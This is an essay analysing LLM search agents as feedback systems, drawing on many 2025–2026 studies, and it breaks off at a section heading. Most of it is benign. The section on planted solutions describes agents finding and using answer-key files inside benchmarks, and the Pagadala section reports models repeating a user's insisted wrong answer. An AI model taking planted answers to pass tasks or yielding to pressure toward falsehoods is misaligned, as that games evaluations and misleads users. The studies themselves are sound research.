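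Under the error reading, the search loop looks much more like a mechanical feedback system. The question's conditions set the standard, the search results show the current state, and the model compares the two. The model can do this without knowing the answer because it only has to tell whether a candidate fits, just as a crossword solver can reject a word of the wrong length without knowing the right one.

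The lighthouse question is unusually convenient, however, because it states the conditions its answer must meet. Zhao and colleagues took their questions from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people ask one another for explanations, and the experts had to list what a complete answer would need. As they collected documents, they often found missing assumptions or overlapping aspects and revised the list. A model researching such a question may likewise change its standard as it reads, whereas a torpedo follows a moving target but doesn't move it. If the standard shifts toward whatever the model has already found, the error will shrink even though the evidence hasn't improved.

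### Where does the comparison happen?

An engineer can find the comparator in a cruise control. In an ordinary search loop, the computations that write the next query would also have to do the comparing, and no separate part ensures that they do.

AgentLoop adds such a part. After each round, a verifier outside the main model receives the question, the draft answer and a summary of the evidence. It records whether the answer is complete, which requirements remain unmet, whether another tool call is needed, how confident it is and what has gone wrong. After the second lighthouse search, its list of unmet requirements should include the date. A controller then searches again, has the model write up what it already has, or stops. Separating searching from writing up is useful because, if the second set of results had included the Skell Rock page and the model had overlooked it, the model would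 have needed to use that page rather than search a third time.

In AgentLoop, the recorded error clearly affects behaviour. Zheng and colleagues report up to 76.85 per cent fewer tool calls than in the systems they compared it with, and when they disabled this part of the control, the agent ran for longer and its accuracy fell substantially. But the verifier is also a language model, so it can approve a bad answer, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees can stop a thermostat from heating a cold room. AgentLoop writes the error down, so an engineer can inspect it instead of having to infer the comparison from the queries.

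### Is the search loop predictive?

If the search loop is teleological, the 1943 classification places it low on a scale of prediction. Prediction in that paper means extrapolating a target's path, as a cat does when chasing a mouse and an amoeba does not. Skell Rock does not move, so the model has no path to extrapolate, and the lighthouse search ranks with the amoeba's behavior.

Language models predict the next token, but that is a prediction about the text they are producing, not about a target's location. Choosing a query also takes some foresight, because the model has to pick words that a suitable page is likely to contain. This might count as first-order prediction, since it is a little like throwing a stone at a fixed mark, where the thrower has to foresee only the stone's path. The comparison is loose, because a query has no such path.

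A stronger case would be an agent that tracks a changing air fare, estimates when it will fall and searches again then. Like the cat, it would extrapolate one path through time, although the 1943 paper also requires a dimension of space. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents model their surroundings and forecast the result of an action before taking it, which an ordinary search loop need not do. The scale ranks the lighthouse search below a cat because the scale was built around moving targets, and it does not cover predictions about words.

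### What the equations show and what they assume

Wang and colleagues put their mapping, with the context as state, the model as regulator and the tool result as feedback, into two equations:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ)

Here *c* is the context, *a* is an action such as a query, *o* is the result, and *t* is the step number. The function *f* updates the context, and π is the model, which gives each possible action a probability based on the context.

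In the lighthouse search, *c*₁ contains the question, *a*₁ is the query about striped lighthouses before 1850, and *o*₁ is the page about Arden Point. The updated context *c*₂ contains all three. The second query depends on *c*₂, so the equations allow the result of one action to influence the next. The answer from memory has no *o*, and the fixed pipeline has one *o* but no later query that it can influence.

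They don't show that anything useful travels along that route. A program that sent the query "lighthouse" at every step, whatever its context contained, would satisfy both equations. Nor is there a goal in them. For automated research, Wang and colleagues write a second pair:

*H*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*H*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

*q*ₜ₊₁ = Design(*H*ₜ₊₁, ResearchGoal)

*H* is the current set of hypotheses, *e* is the new evidence and *q* is the next search or experiment. The goal now helps to determine the next query, so this is much closer to the error reading. But the equations still allow an agent to collect papers while its hypotheses stay the same, and Wang and colleagues list this as a way the loop can fail. They recommend that each new query address the most uncertain hypothesis and that the harness reject queries unrelated to any current hypothesis, neither of which the architecture guarantees.

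Zhang and colleagues do include a distance from the goal, which they write as

*V*(*s*ₜ) = *d*(*s*ₜ, Ω*).

The state *s* is the context plus any lasting memory, Ω* is the set of states consistent with the goal, and *d* is a distance measure suited to the task. They call a run stable if *V* does not increase, on average, from one step to the next. With the number of unmet conditions as *d*, the lighthouse search scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, so it never moves away from the goal. But the analyst chooses *d*, and the system need not compute it. *V* can fall through luck or because the search engine is good, so a fall doesn't establish that the error controlled the behaviour, as the 1943 definition requires.

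Calling the context the state is also a problem. A room has a temperature whether or not a thermometer registers it, and the context is more like the thermometer's reading than the room. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) assumes that an agent cannot observe the true state of its surroundings, and so gives the agent a "belief state" that it keeps updating. If the page about Skell Rock has the date wrong and the lamp first shone in 1853, the context shows no unmet condition, and the model stops with a false answer. The run could still pass the feedback test, because measured error could have controlled the whole search.

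In that survey's loop, the environment also returns a reward after each action, which a search engine doesn't do. Nothing on the page about Arden Point shows that it is the wrong lighthouse, so the model can detect the error only by comparing the page with the question. Calling the tool result a feedback signal assumes that the model makes this comparison.

The architecture therefore permits negative feedback but does not ensure it. A search loop is teleological in the 1943 sense if the remaining error controls its queries, and the record of one successful search can't establish this. A script with the same three lighthouse queries written in advance would produce the same table. Someone could distinguish the two by editing the page about Arden Point to say that it meets all four conditions. If the remaining error controls the model's queries, the model will stop there and answer, while the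 script will send its second query anyway.

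## Do search results change what the model does next?

The lighthouse search and the script with three fixed queries would leave the same transcript. Feedback requires that a different result would have led to a different next step, which a single run can't show. To test this, an experimenter can change what the environment returns, keep everything before that point the same, and see what the model does next.

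In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the loop is closed at step *t* if swapping the result *o* for some other result *o*′ changes the probabilities of the next action:

π(· | *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*)) ≠ π(· | *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*′)).

Software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the search results are identical. An experimenter therefore has to compare many runs or turn the randomness off. Passing this intervention test shows only that search results change what the model does, and the change could be for the worse.

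### What search logs leave open

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests sent in the second half of 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a search service that researchers' AI agents can call. A small language model labelled how each query differed from the one before. About 37 per cent of the changes moved to another aspect of the same topic, 32 per cent nearly repeated the previous query, 22 per cent narrowed it and 9 per cent broadened it.

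They then ran the queries again to recover the results, and counted how many of the new words in each query had appeared in earlier results. On average, 54 per cent had. The figure was 78 per cent when the agent narrowed its query and 21 per cent when it nearly repeated itself.

Ning and colleagues say that this doesn't establish that the results caused the changes, as the lighthouse search shows. The second query added the word "keeper", which the page about Arden Point would contain. But the model could also have taken the word from the user's question, which the search service never receives. The same query added "island" because Arden Point is on the mainland. If the page never used that word, the measure would count it as unrelated to the result, although the result prompted it. Corrections often add words that weren't on the last page, since the model needs to search for whatever that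 page lacked. The figure for near-repeats is also low partly because a query that adds no new words scores zero.

In sessions aimed at finding a fact, near-repeats made up 43 per cent of changes by the ninth step. A model might do this because it ignored its results or because it was cautious and wanted to check an answer. The logs don't record which models sent the queries or whether they succeeded.

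In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that changed the user's question but did not directly alter the search results. They took detailed research questions, removed limits of time and place, technical terms and stated preferences, and gave both versions to DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4. With the vaguest questions, all three agents retrieved a larger share of documents they had not retrieved before. But the share of new query words that came from earlier documents did not rise, and for DR Tulu and Tongyi it fell.

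### Deleting one page and running the rest again

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, ran a close version of the intervention test. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It could search up to four times. For each document the agent read, they deleted it, kept the earlier part of the run unchanged, and replayed the rest with random sampling turned off.

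In one example, an agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent put her name in its next query and found the party. Without the first passage, it would not have had her name to search for.

For each deletion, they measured whether the answer got worse, whether the next query retrieved fewer of the needed passages, and whether the agent took more turns. They rescaled the three measures to run from 0 to 1 and added them. A document whose deletion changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4 (the last figure is lower because the raw change in turns ran from −2 to 3). The median score over 23,322 deletions was exactly 1.4, so deleting a typical document had no measurable effect. But 35.7 per cent of the documents scored above 1.4 even though they were of no use to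 a reader who had only that document and the question.

The null results are weaker evidence against feedback than they appear. The agent normally received up to ten documents per search, so deleting one left others that might contain the same fact. A controller with ten thermometers would also behave the same if someone removed one. The experiment also scored the next query by what it retrieved, so a reworded query could count as unchanged. Some of the positive results may be noise, because a language model's output can vary even with random sampling turned off. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not claim that their figures hold for other models.

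A harness can also lose evidence after the search engine has found it. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this step by holding the retrieved pages fixed, changing which of their passages reach the agent, and comparing the later searches and answers.

The order of results can matter as well as their content. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in small invented worlds, the order of the early evidence seemed to affect final answers more when agents had to search than when they received all the evidence at once. Time spent on a dead end also tended to keep agents on unproductive paths, which the longer context did not fully explain. In these tests, earlier results influenced later steps, but not in the way a correction would.

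### Removing every page that supports the answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a harsher intervention on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents. The experimenters removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. They tested GLM 5.0 and 5.1, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right.

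The six models solved 26.1 per cent of the questions on average with no search tool, presumably from memory, but 6.2 per cent with the depleted collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell furthest, from 44.5 per cent to 8.0.

*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that the models mostly search to confirm what they already believe. That may be right, but an agent that ignored its results should have scored about as well with a useless search tool as with none. The 20-point fall is therefore evidence that search results do change answers. Some of the lost answers may even reflect sensible behaviour, such as a model dropping a correct guess after finding no support for it. The comparison is imperfect because a search tool also makes the run much longer, whatever the results contain.

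The same researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries drew it from the model's own reasoning and not from a retrieved document. This is weaker evidence against feedback than it seems, because a search result can control the next query without supplying any of its words. This happens, for example, if the lighthouse model rejects Corrow Island because of the date a result gives for it, then proposes Skell Rock from memory.

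Another of their measurements is harder to explain away. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The rate was 24.7 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 32.2 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2, which was the highest.

### Invented documents

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a language model, Gemma-4-31B, which invented one document of about a hundred words for each query. The study controlled whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the document was relevant to the query, and whether its claims were true. It set one of these properties to 0 or 50 per cent while keeping the other two at 100. Including the fully reliable setting, there were seven conditions.

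The experiment covered 12 systems: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and six open systems with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each system answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus in every condition, with at most 100 searches per question, for 33,600 runs in all. The table gives results for three of the systems, as percentages of runs.

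| System | Documents | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | reliable | 71.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 0 |
| | all irrelevant | 31.2 | 24.8 | 44.0 | 0 |
| | all false | 29.0 | 26.0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | reliable | 63.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 32.0 |
| | all irrelevant | 24.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 70.0 |
| | all false | 24.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 63.5 |
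| Search-R1 | reliable | 80.2 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | all irrelevant | 14.5 | 79.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| | all false | 10.5 | 89.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems depend heavily on what the search returns, but they respond to bad documents differently. GPT-5-mini at low effort often declined to answer. At high effort it usually kept searching until it reached the limit. Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to search, nearly always answered anyway and was usually wrong.

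Making the sources look untrustworthy had less effect. When every document came from an obviously disreputable website, Search-R1 was right in 79.0 per cent of runs, hardly fewer than before. Ignoring the poor sources did not hurt its accuracy, because the facts in the documents were still true. GPT-5-mini at high effort did respond to the bad sources, and ran out of searches in 62.7 per cent of runs.

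The wording of the queries is more relevant to this question. GPT-5-nano put an exact phrase in quotation marks in about 30 per cent of its queries when the documents were good, and in about 50 per cent when they were all irrelevant. When sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT systems and DR-Tulu more often named a particular website or publication to search. Rousseau and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory, but they controlled the documents, so the change in documents probably caused the change in queries.

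Most of the small specialised systems hardly changed the number of searches they made. False documents changed Search-R1's answers much more than how long it searched. In this respect it resembles the fixed pipeline, where a search result can change the answer but can't trigger another search.

### Ignored or rejected?

When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. The model could have reached the same correct answers either by ignoring the documents and answering from memory, which would be a failure of feedback, or by comparing the documents with what it already knew and rejecting them, which would be feedback working well.

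Rousseau and colleagues also ran the systems with no search tool. GPT-5-mini at medium effort then got 65.5 per cent of the HotpotQA questions right, so the false documents lowered its score by only about five points. This result confirms that the model knew many of the answers, but both explanations predict it.

Search-R1's results are easier to interpret. Without search, it answered 32 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. With false documents, it was right in only 42 of all 400 runs (10.5 per cent). Even if all 42 correct answers were to HotpotQA questions, that would be only 21 per cent of the 200 HotpotQA runs. It did worse with false documents than with none, so it can't have been ignoring them, and often it can't have rejected them either.

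GPT-5-mini's results on BrowseComp-Plus at least show that it does not ignore documents in general. It answered only about 2 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly from memory. With reliable documents, it was right in 81 per cent of runs across BrowseComp-Plus and HotpotQA combined. Even if it was right in every HotpotQA run, it must have been right in at least 62 per cent of the BrowseComp-Plus runs, and almost all of those correct answers must have come from the documents.

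Finding out what a model did with a particular false document requires looking at its next step. A model that rejects the document has a reason to search again or check another source, while one that ignores it should write the same next query whatever the document contained. The GPT systems generally searched more when the documents were bad, which suggests that they rejected at least some of those documents.

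The models' written reasoning is of limited help. Rousseau and colleagues had another model check 15,400 steps for comments that documents were untrustworthy, irrelevant or false. Search-R1 almost never made such comments. When every document was irrelevant, SpiqaDR, a 3-billion-parameter system, mentioned irrelevance in most of the sampled steps, but over half of its answers were still wrong.

### Complete solutions planted in the environment

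While false documents test whether a model resists bad information, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use good information they haven't asked for. They planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it.

Their agents worked at a computer and did not use a search engine, but the loop is the same because each command's output comes back into the context. The three benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks; SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in published software; and AppWorld, which consists of everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete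 solution to this task".

Engländer and colleagues counted a solution as discovered if a command brought it to the agent's context, and as used ("interaction" is their term) if any later command referred to it, even just to open the file. They ran each task ten times and estimated the chance of at least one use in *k* attempts. If *c* of the *n* attempts used the solution, then for that task

interaction@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

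where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 3 uses in 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 0.3 and interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Discovery has the same formula. The figures below are for single attempts.

| Benchmark | Discovered | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

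The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b received the help text in 97.5 per cent of runs but called the solution command, which would have given it the answer, in 0.5 per cent. Its success rate rose only from 40.5 to 43.1 per cent.

**Reasoning budget.** With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often on two of the benchmarks. Between low and high effort, use rose from 11 to 37 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8 to 17 per cent on SWE-Bench. In AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every level. Part of the increase came from the model discovering the solution more often, but on Terminal-Bench use also rose among runs that had discovered it, from 18 to 46 per cent.

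Giving agents a dedicated file editor made them less likely to use the solution. For gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench, use fell from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent in one harness and from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent in another, although the editor improved the model's success rate in both. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with an editor starts editing without first looking around.

On Terminal-Bench, the rate was 23 per cent with the basic prompt, 29 per cent with an instruction to explore first, and 37 per cent with an instruction to investigate every file the agent found. The last prompt also gave the best success rate on the original benchmark, which had no planted solution.

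Command A models trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2 per cent of them at the first attempt, against 34.5 per cent for models trained on a broader range of command-line tasks. But the AppWorld-trained models used the planted solution less often, 3.7 per cent against 6.3. On SWE-Bench, however, the model trained on similar tasks (software bugs) used the solution more often than the one trained on command-line tasks. Three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to unexpected information did not work.

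### Did the agents think the solution was off limits?

Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", a tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant observations. But a model might also leave a planted solution alone because it doesn't regard using it as part of the task, or because it was trained not to cheat, much as a student might ignore an answer key found in an exam room.

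The idea that the agents avoided the solution file on principle does not fit the Terminal-Bench evidence well. The prompt told them that they must investigate every file they discovered, so leaving solution.sh unopened meant disobeying an instruction. The file's name did not deter them, because gpt-oss-120b used the solution about as often when the file was called README.md (37.5 per cent against 37.1). More reasoning also led to more use of the solution, although it would have given a model that objected to using the file more opportunity to avoid it.

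For runs in which the agent never used the solution, the researchers also used GLM-4.7 to review the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no suspicion of a trap in any run. Depending on the model and benchmark, at most 4.9 per cent of these runs contained a stated preference for solving the task independently. On SWE-Bench, more than 96 per cent contained no mention of the solution. This is good evidence against deliberate refusal, but it is not conclusive, because training could discourage a model from using answer keys without leading it to write down a reason.

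The alternative is more plausible for the other two benchmarks. AppWorld's prompt described the job as completing tasks with apps, and a command that gives the answer isn't much like an app. The SWE-Bench prompt suggested five steps, from reading the code to checking unusual cases, none of which involved looking for a finished solution. Every file name the researchers tried on SWE-Bench contained the word "solution", so the README comparison doesn't cover that benchmark.

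Another result fits both explanations. Use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37 to 53 per cent when the harness inserted a message, just as the agent found the file, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The message may have drawn the agent's attention to the file or implied that using it was allowed. Researchers could separate these explanations by planting an aid that nobody could mistake for cheating, such as a colleague's note about which part of the program is broken.

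### Are these agents open-loop?

Engländer and colleagues call current agents "open-loop sequence generators", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The original benchmark did not contain solution.sh, so every run that opened it changed course because of what the environment returned. On Terminal-Bench, between 37 and 50 per cent of all runs opened it, which is a positive result on the intervention test.

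A published transcript shows part of an AppWorld run in which gpt-oss-120b had to send a phone message. It requested the help text and listed the available apps in its reasoning, including "solution". It then looked up the phone commands, worked out that it needed to log in first, and looked up how. Each step seems to depend on the previous step's output, though a transcript can't prove it. The help text also advertised the solution, but the agent used only the part that suited its plan.

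A thermostat likewise won't switch on a second heater that someone leaves in a cold room, but it is still a closed-loop system. Negative feedback requires a response to the error, not to everything that might help. The planted solutions therefore measure how wide a range of information can change what an agent does, and for these agents the range was narrow.

Wang and colleagues use the term "feedback blindness" for a model's failure to respond to the result of its own action. The term fits a model that sends the same query whatever the last search returned, but not the AppWorld agent, which used the result it had asked for and passed over something else in it.

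Wang and colleagues recommend prompts that make a model acknowledge the last tool result before it plans the next action. Engländer and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which told the agent to stop and reflect on the outcome of every command. It made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench, where the use of planted solutions rose from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent. The instruction might do more to reduce true feedback blindness, which the planted solutions don't measure.

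Getting a result into the written reasoning may matter. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports tests with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a task that involved moving log files. The experimenters made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they never moved the locked file, and they moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs and 41 of 104, respectively. When the experimenters gave them the locked-file history with the reasoning written for the unlocked version, they moved the locked file in 43 and 41 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history affected the action in at most two pairs.

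In these two models, a fact in the context changed the action almost entirely through what the model wrote about it. If larger models work the same way, a search result that never appears in the reasoning will rarely affect the next query. That would help explain why so many agents on SWE-Bench carried on as if the solution weren't there.

These rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. *Bridge Evidence* used a model with 7 billion parameters, *DeepStress* tested nothing stronger than GPT-5-mini, and the models in *LiveBrowseComp* date from May 2026 or earlier. Better models may well respond to more of what they find, as gpt-oss-120b did when it reasoned for longer. But GLM-4.7 solved 63 per cent of the original AppWorld tasks, far more than gpt-oss-120b, yet called the solution command in only 0.3 per cent of runs. Anyone who controls the harness could run the intervention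 test on a newer model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because the test only requires changing a search result.

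## Do the model's corrections bring it closer to the answer?

Search results often change what a model does next, but negative feedback also requires that the changes reduce the error and that the search end once the error is gone. A search can instead leave the error unchanged, increase it, or continue after the answer is in the context. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found examples of each, although the evidence that errors grow during a search is weaker than it first looks.

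### A wrong answer in the conversation

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open models 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus without giving them any evidence. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers put its answer into a new conversation, either as an earlier reply from the model or as the user's belief. They also controlled which passages the model could read.

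In the main experiment, the models had no search tool. They received passages that contained the right answer, and only the wrong answer in the conversation varied. In one version the assistant had stated it flatly, and in another the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline with the same passages but no wrong answer.

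| Model | Questions | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 285 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 523 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 542 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | −2.0 | −12.6 |

Nemotron often repeated the wrong answer even when the right one was in its input. gpt-oss lost accuracy mainly by declining to answer. Of the 468 questions it had got right from the passages alone, it declined to answer 34 when the user insisted on a wrong answer, and gave the user's answer to 19. Declining at least avoids the wrong answer, but it doesn't supply the right one.

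The passages still corrected most of the errors in every model. With the confident wrong answer in place, Pagadala and colleagues compared passages that contained the right answer with passages on the same topic that didn't. The passages with the right answer raised accuracy by 57 points for Nemotron and by 92 to 95 points for the other three models, so the confident earlier answer was a serious obstacle only for Nemotron.

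Agents that have to find the evidence themselves do worse. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents that Qwen3.5 and Nemotron retrieved rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, well within the noise. Each result showed only a title and a short preview, and the agent had to open the page to read the rest. Even when the experimenters put an answer-bearing page at the top of the first list of results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 per cent of runs.

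The experimenters then put the decisive passage directly into the context. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with adding a neutral passage. The test used only about 25 questions per model, so these figures are imprecise, but the gain for Qwen3.5 is too large to be chance. Qwen3.5 corrected itself well once it had the decisive passage, so its main problem was measurement, which here means finding that passage.

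Some stronger models also hold on to errors. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, a user offered a wrong hypothesis before the search began. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and the share of its runs that found any opposing evidence fell by 41 points. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points, although it found opposing evidence as often as before. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss. A model can therefore keep an error because of where it searches or how it uses what it finds. Telling agents to look harder did not reliably help. In some tests, they opened more opposing documents but their accuracy fell.

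### Does a wrong turn reinforce itself?

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, studied search failures that occurred without a planted mistake. They took 300 questions from each of several benchmarks and labelled every failed search by the earliest stage at which it became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that combine several obscure clues, about 78 per cent of the failures became unrecoverable when the model chose a search direction. On GAIA, a more varied set of tasks for AI assistants, the figure was about 6 per cent.

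Typically, an agent had several plausible directions, chose one before comparing them, and kept searching in that direction. In the lighthouse search, an agent doing this would settle on Corrow Island after the second query and use its remaining searches on the island's history.

Zhou and colleagues measured two habits that might prevent this. One is the share of queries that investigate a specific candidate. The other is how often the search changes direction, calculated as

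switch rate = (*T* − 1) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of queries and *T* is the number of unbroken stretches spent on one direction. Suppose a search makes two general queries, then three about Arden Point, then five about Corrow Island. Eight of its ten queries concern a candidate, and its switch rate is (3 − 1)/10, or 0.2.

Searches that scored high on both investigating candidates and switching succeeded most often. Those that investigated candidates but rarely switched succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and those that switched often without investigating any candidate succeeded 26 per cent. These are correlations, and easier questions may allow a search to do both.

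Their remedy, HypoSearch, has a model propose up to five hypotheses, runs a short separate search on each, and compares the evidence before choosing. On a small subset of BrowseComp, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't depend on comparing hypotheses. Every score on this subset is a multiple of one-sixtieth, which suggests that it has 60 questions and that HypoSearch got only one more right than the five ordinary searches did. HypoSearch did slightly better than the alternatives with all three models tested, and it used about a third fewer tool calls than five full searches, so it is probably useful, though it adds less than the comparison with a single search suggests.

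A search stuck on Corrow Island isn't positive feedback in the strict sense, because its error doesn't grow. It misses one condition when it gets stuck and still misses one when it ends. Its gain is zero, calculated the same way as the heater's.

The agent might become more likely to stay on the wrong candidate, though, because each query about Corrow Island brings more pages about it into the context. That would be positive feedback in the choice of direction, even if the distance from the answer stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues' records can't show whether this happens, since an agent that always stuck with its first idea, however many pages it read, would leave similar records.

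To test whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes, an experimenter has to vary the number of mistakes in its history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task in which the model kept a running total. On each turn it received a word, looked up the word's number in a list and added it. They rewrote the model's earlier outputs so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked its work on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake.

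The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model became. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse as the experimenters added errors. In these models, mistakes caused further mistakes, which is positive feedback in the strict sense. But versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models for success on the task, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context, may explain the difference. The models in current search products also reason before they act, so errors may compound less often in them.

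*Cognitive Bias Signatures* comes closest to running the same test on search. It gave agents either a history of ten steps down a dead end or a neutral history of the same length, and counted the runs in which a later search reached productive documents. Qwen3-Next did so 63.5 percentage points less often after the dead end. Seven other models did so about 4 to 17 points less often, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. Wrong steps can therefore make further wrong steps more likely, but eight of the nine models still reached productive documents in more than 80 per cent of runs after the dead end.

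**Undoing a commitment.** Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, counted how often an agent accepted a claim that its own later evidence contradicted. With GPT-4o in an ordinary research harness, later evidence contradicted 31.7 per cent of accepted claims. The figure was 46.4 per cent when the agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses, and 24.0 per cent when it started from the most plausible.

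DeepRewind adds software that blocks risky commitments to claims. If later evidence contradicts a claim the agent has accepted, the software withdraws it along with any plans and draft text that depended on it. The three figures fell to 13.1, 20.2 and 8.5 per cent. Part of this fall is expected, because a system that accepts fewer doubtful claims has fewer to withdraw. The share of expected findings the agent recovered is a better measure of whether it got closer to its goal, and that share rose by only 3.6 points on average.

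The problem is widely recognised. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes wrong early candidates that later checks fail to reject, and *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that errors spread through the work of all six agents it tested. *FALCA* (2026) tries to correct this through training by pairing the searcher with a "falsifier" that challenges each candidate before the searcher can build on it.

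### Knowing when to stop

A thermostat stops heating when the error is zero, but a model may keep searching even when it has everything it needs to answer.

Nemotron did this in Pagadala and colleagues' experiment. The decisive passage was in its context from the start, yet in 19 of 51 runs it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds. The harness then took away the search tool and asked for a final answer, and the model returned no text. Of the 26 answers it gave in the required format, 21 were right, so it may have been able to answer correctly in many of the failed runs.

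Qwen3.5 behaved much more like a thermostat, acting less when there was less error to correct, as a system under negative feedback should. With the decisive passage in its context, it made about eight searches per run, roughly half as many as in the other conditions, and it was right in 44 of 50 runs.

A stopping rule needs some measure of the remaining error. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) divides a question into the separate claims that its answer depends on, and a small verifier compares each retrieved sentence with each claim. The unsupported claims are like the list of unmet conditions in the lighthouse search, and *HALT* stops searching automatically when none are left.

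HALT was tested on two small agents that used the same search method and differed only in model size. The agent with 3 billion parameters reached its limit of eight rounds without stopping by itself on 78 to 88 per cent of questions. When the claims came from the benchmark's own annotations, HALT cut that agent's searching by 20 to 45 per cent and hardly changed its accuracy. The reduction was smaller when a model had to work out the claims from the question, as it would outside a benchmark.

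The agent with 7 billion parameters had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51 to 79 per cent of questions it stopped before the verifier had found support for every claim. When Roh and Han forced it to keep searching on 511 of these questions from HotpotQA, the share it answered correctly rose from 16.2 to 32.3 per cent. A model that stops by itself may therefore have stopped for a reason unrelated to the error.

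Searching too long can also make an answer worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then declined. It also estimates that models search 70.5 per cent more than they need to. This estimate is less informative because it counts every search after the model first has the right answer as unnecessary, even when the answer is still uncertain and worth checking.

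Some harnesses now make the decision to stop searching explicit. In *EigentSearch-Q+*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a tool for recording whether its evidence was sufficient, and blocked it from repeating a query. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points with GPT-4.1, 3.8 with GPT-5.1 and 0.6 with MiniMax M2.5, while the agent used about 1.4 times as many tokens. They also added tools for planning queries and extracting evidence, so better stopping may explain little of the gains.

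### When the target moves

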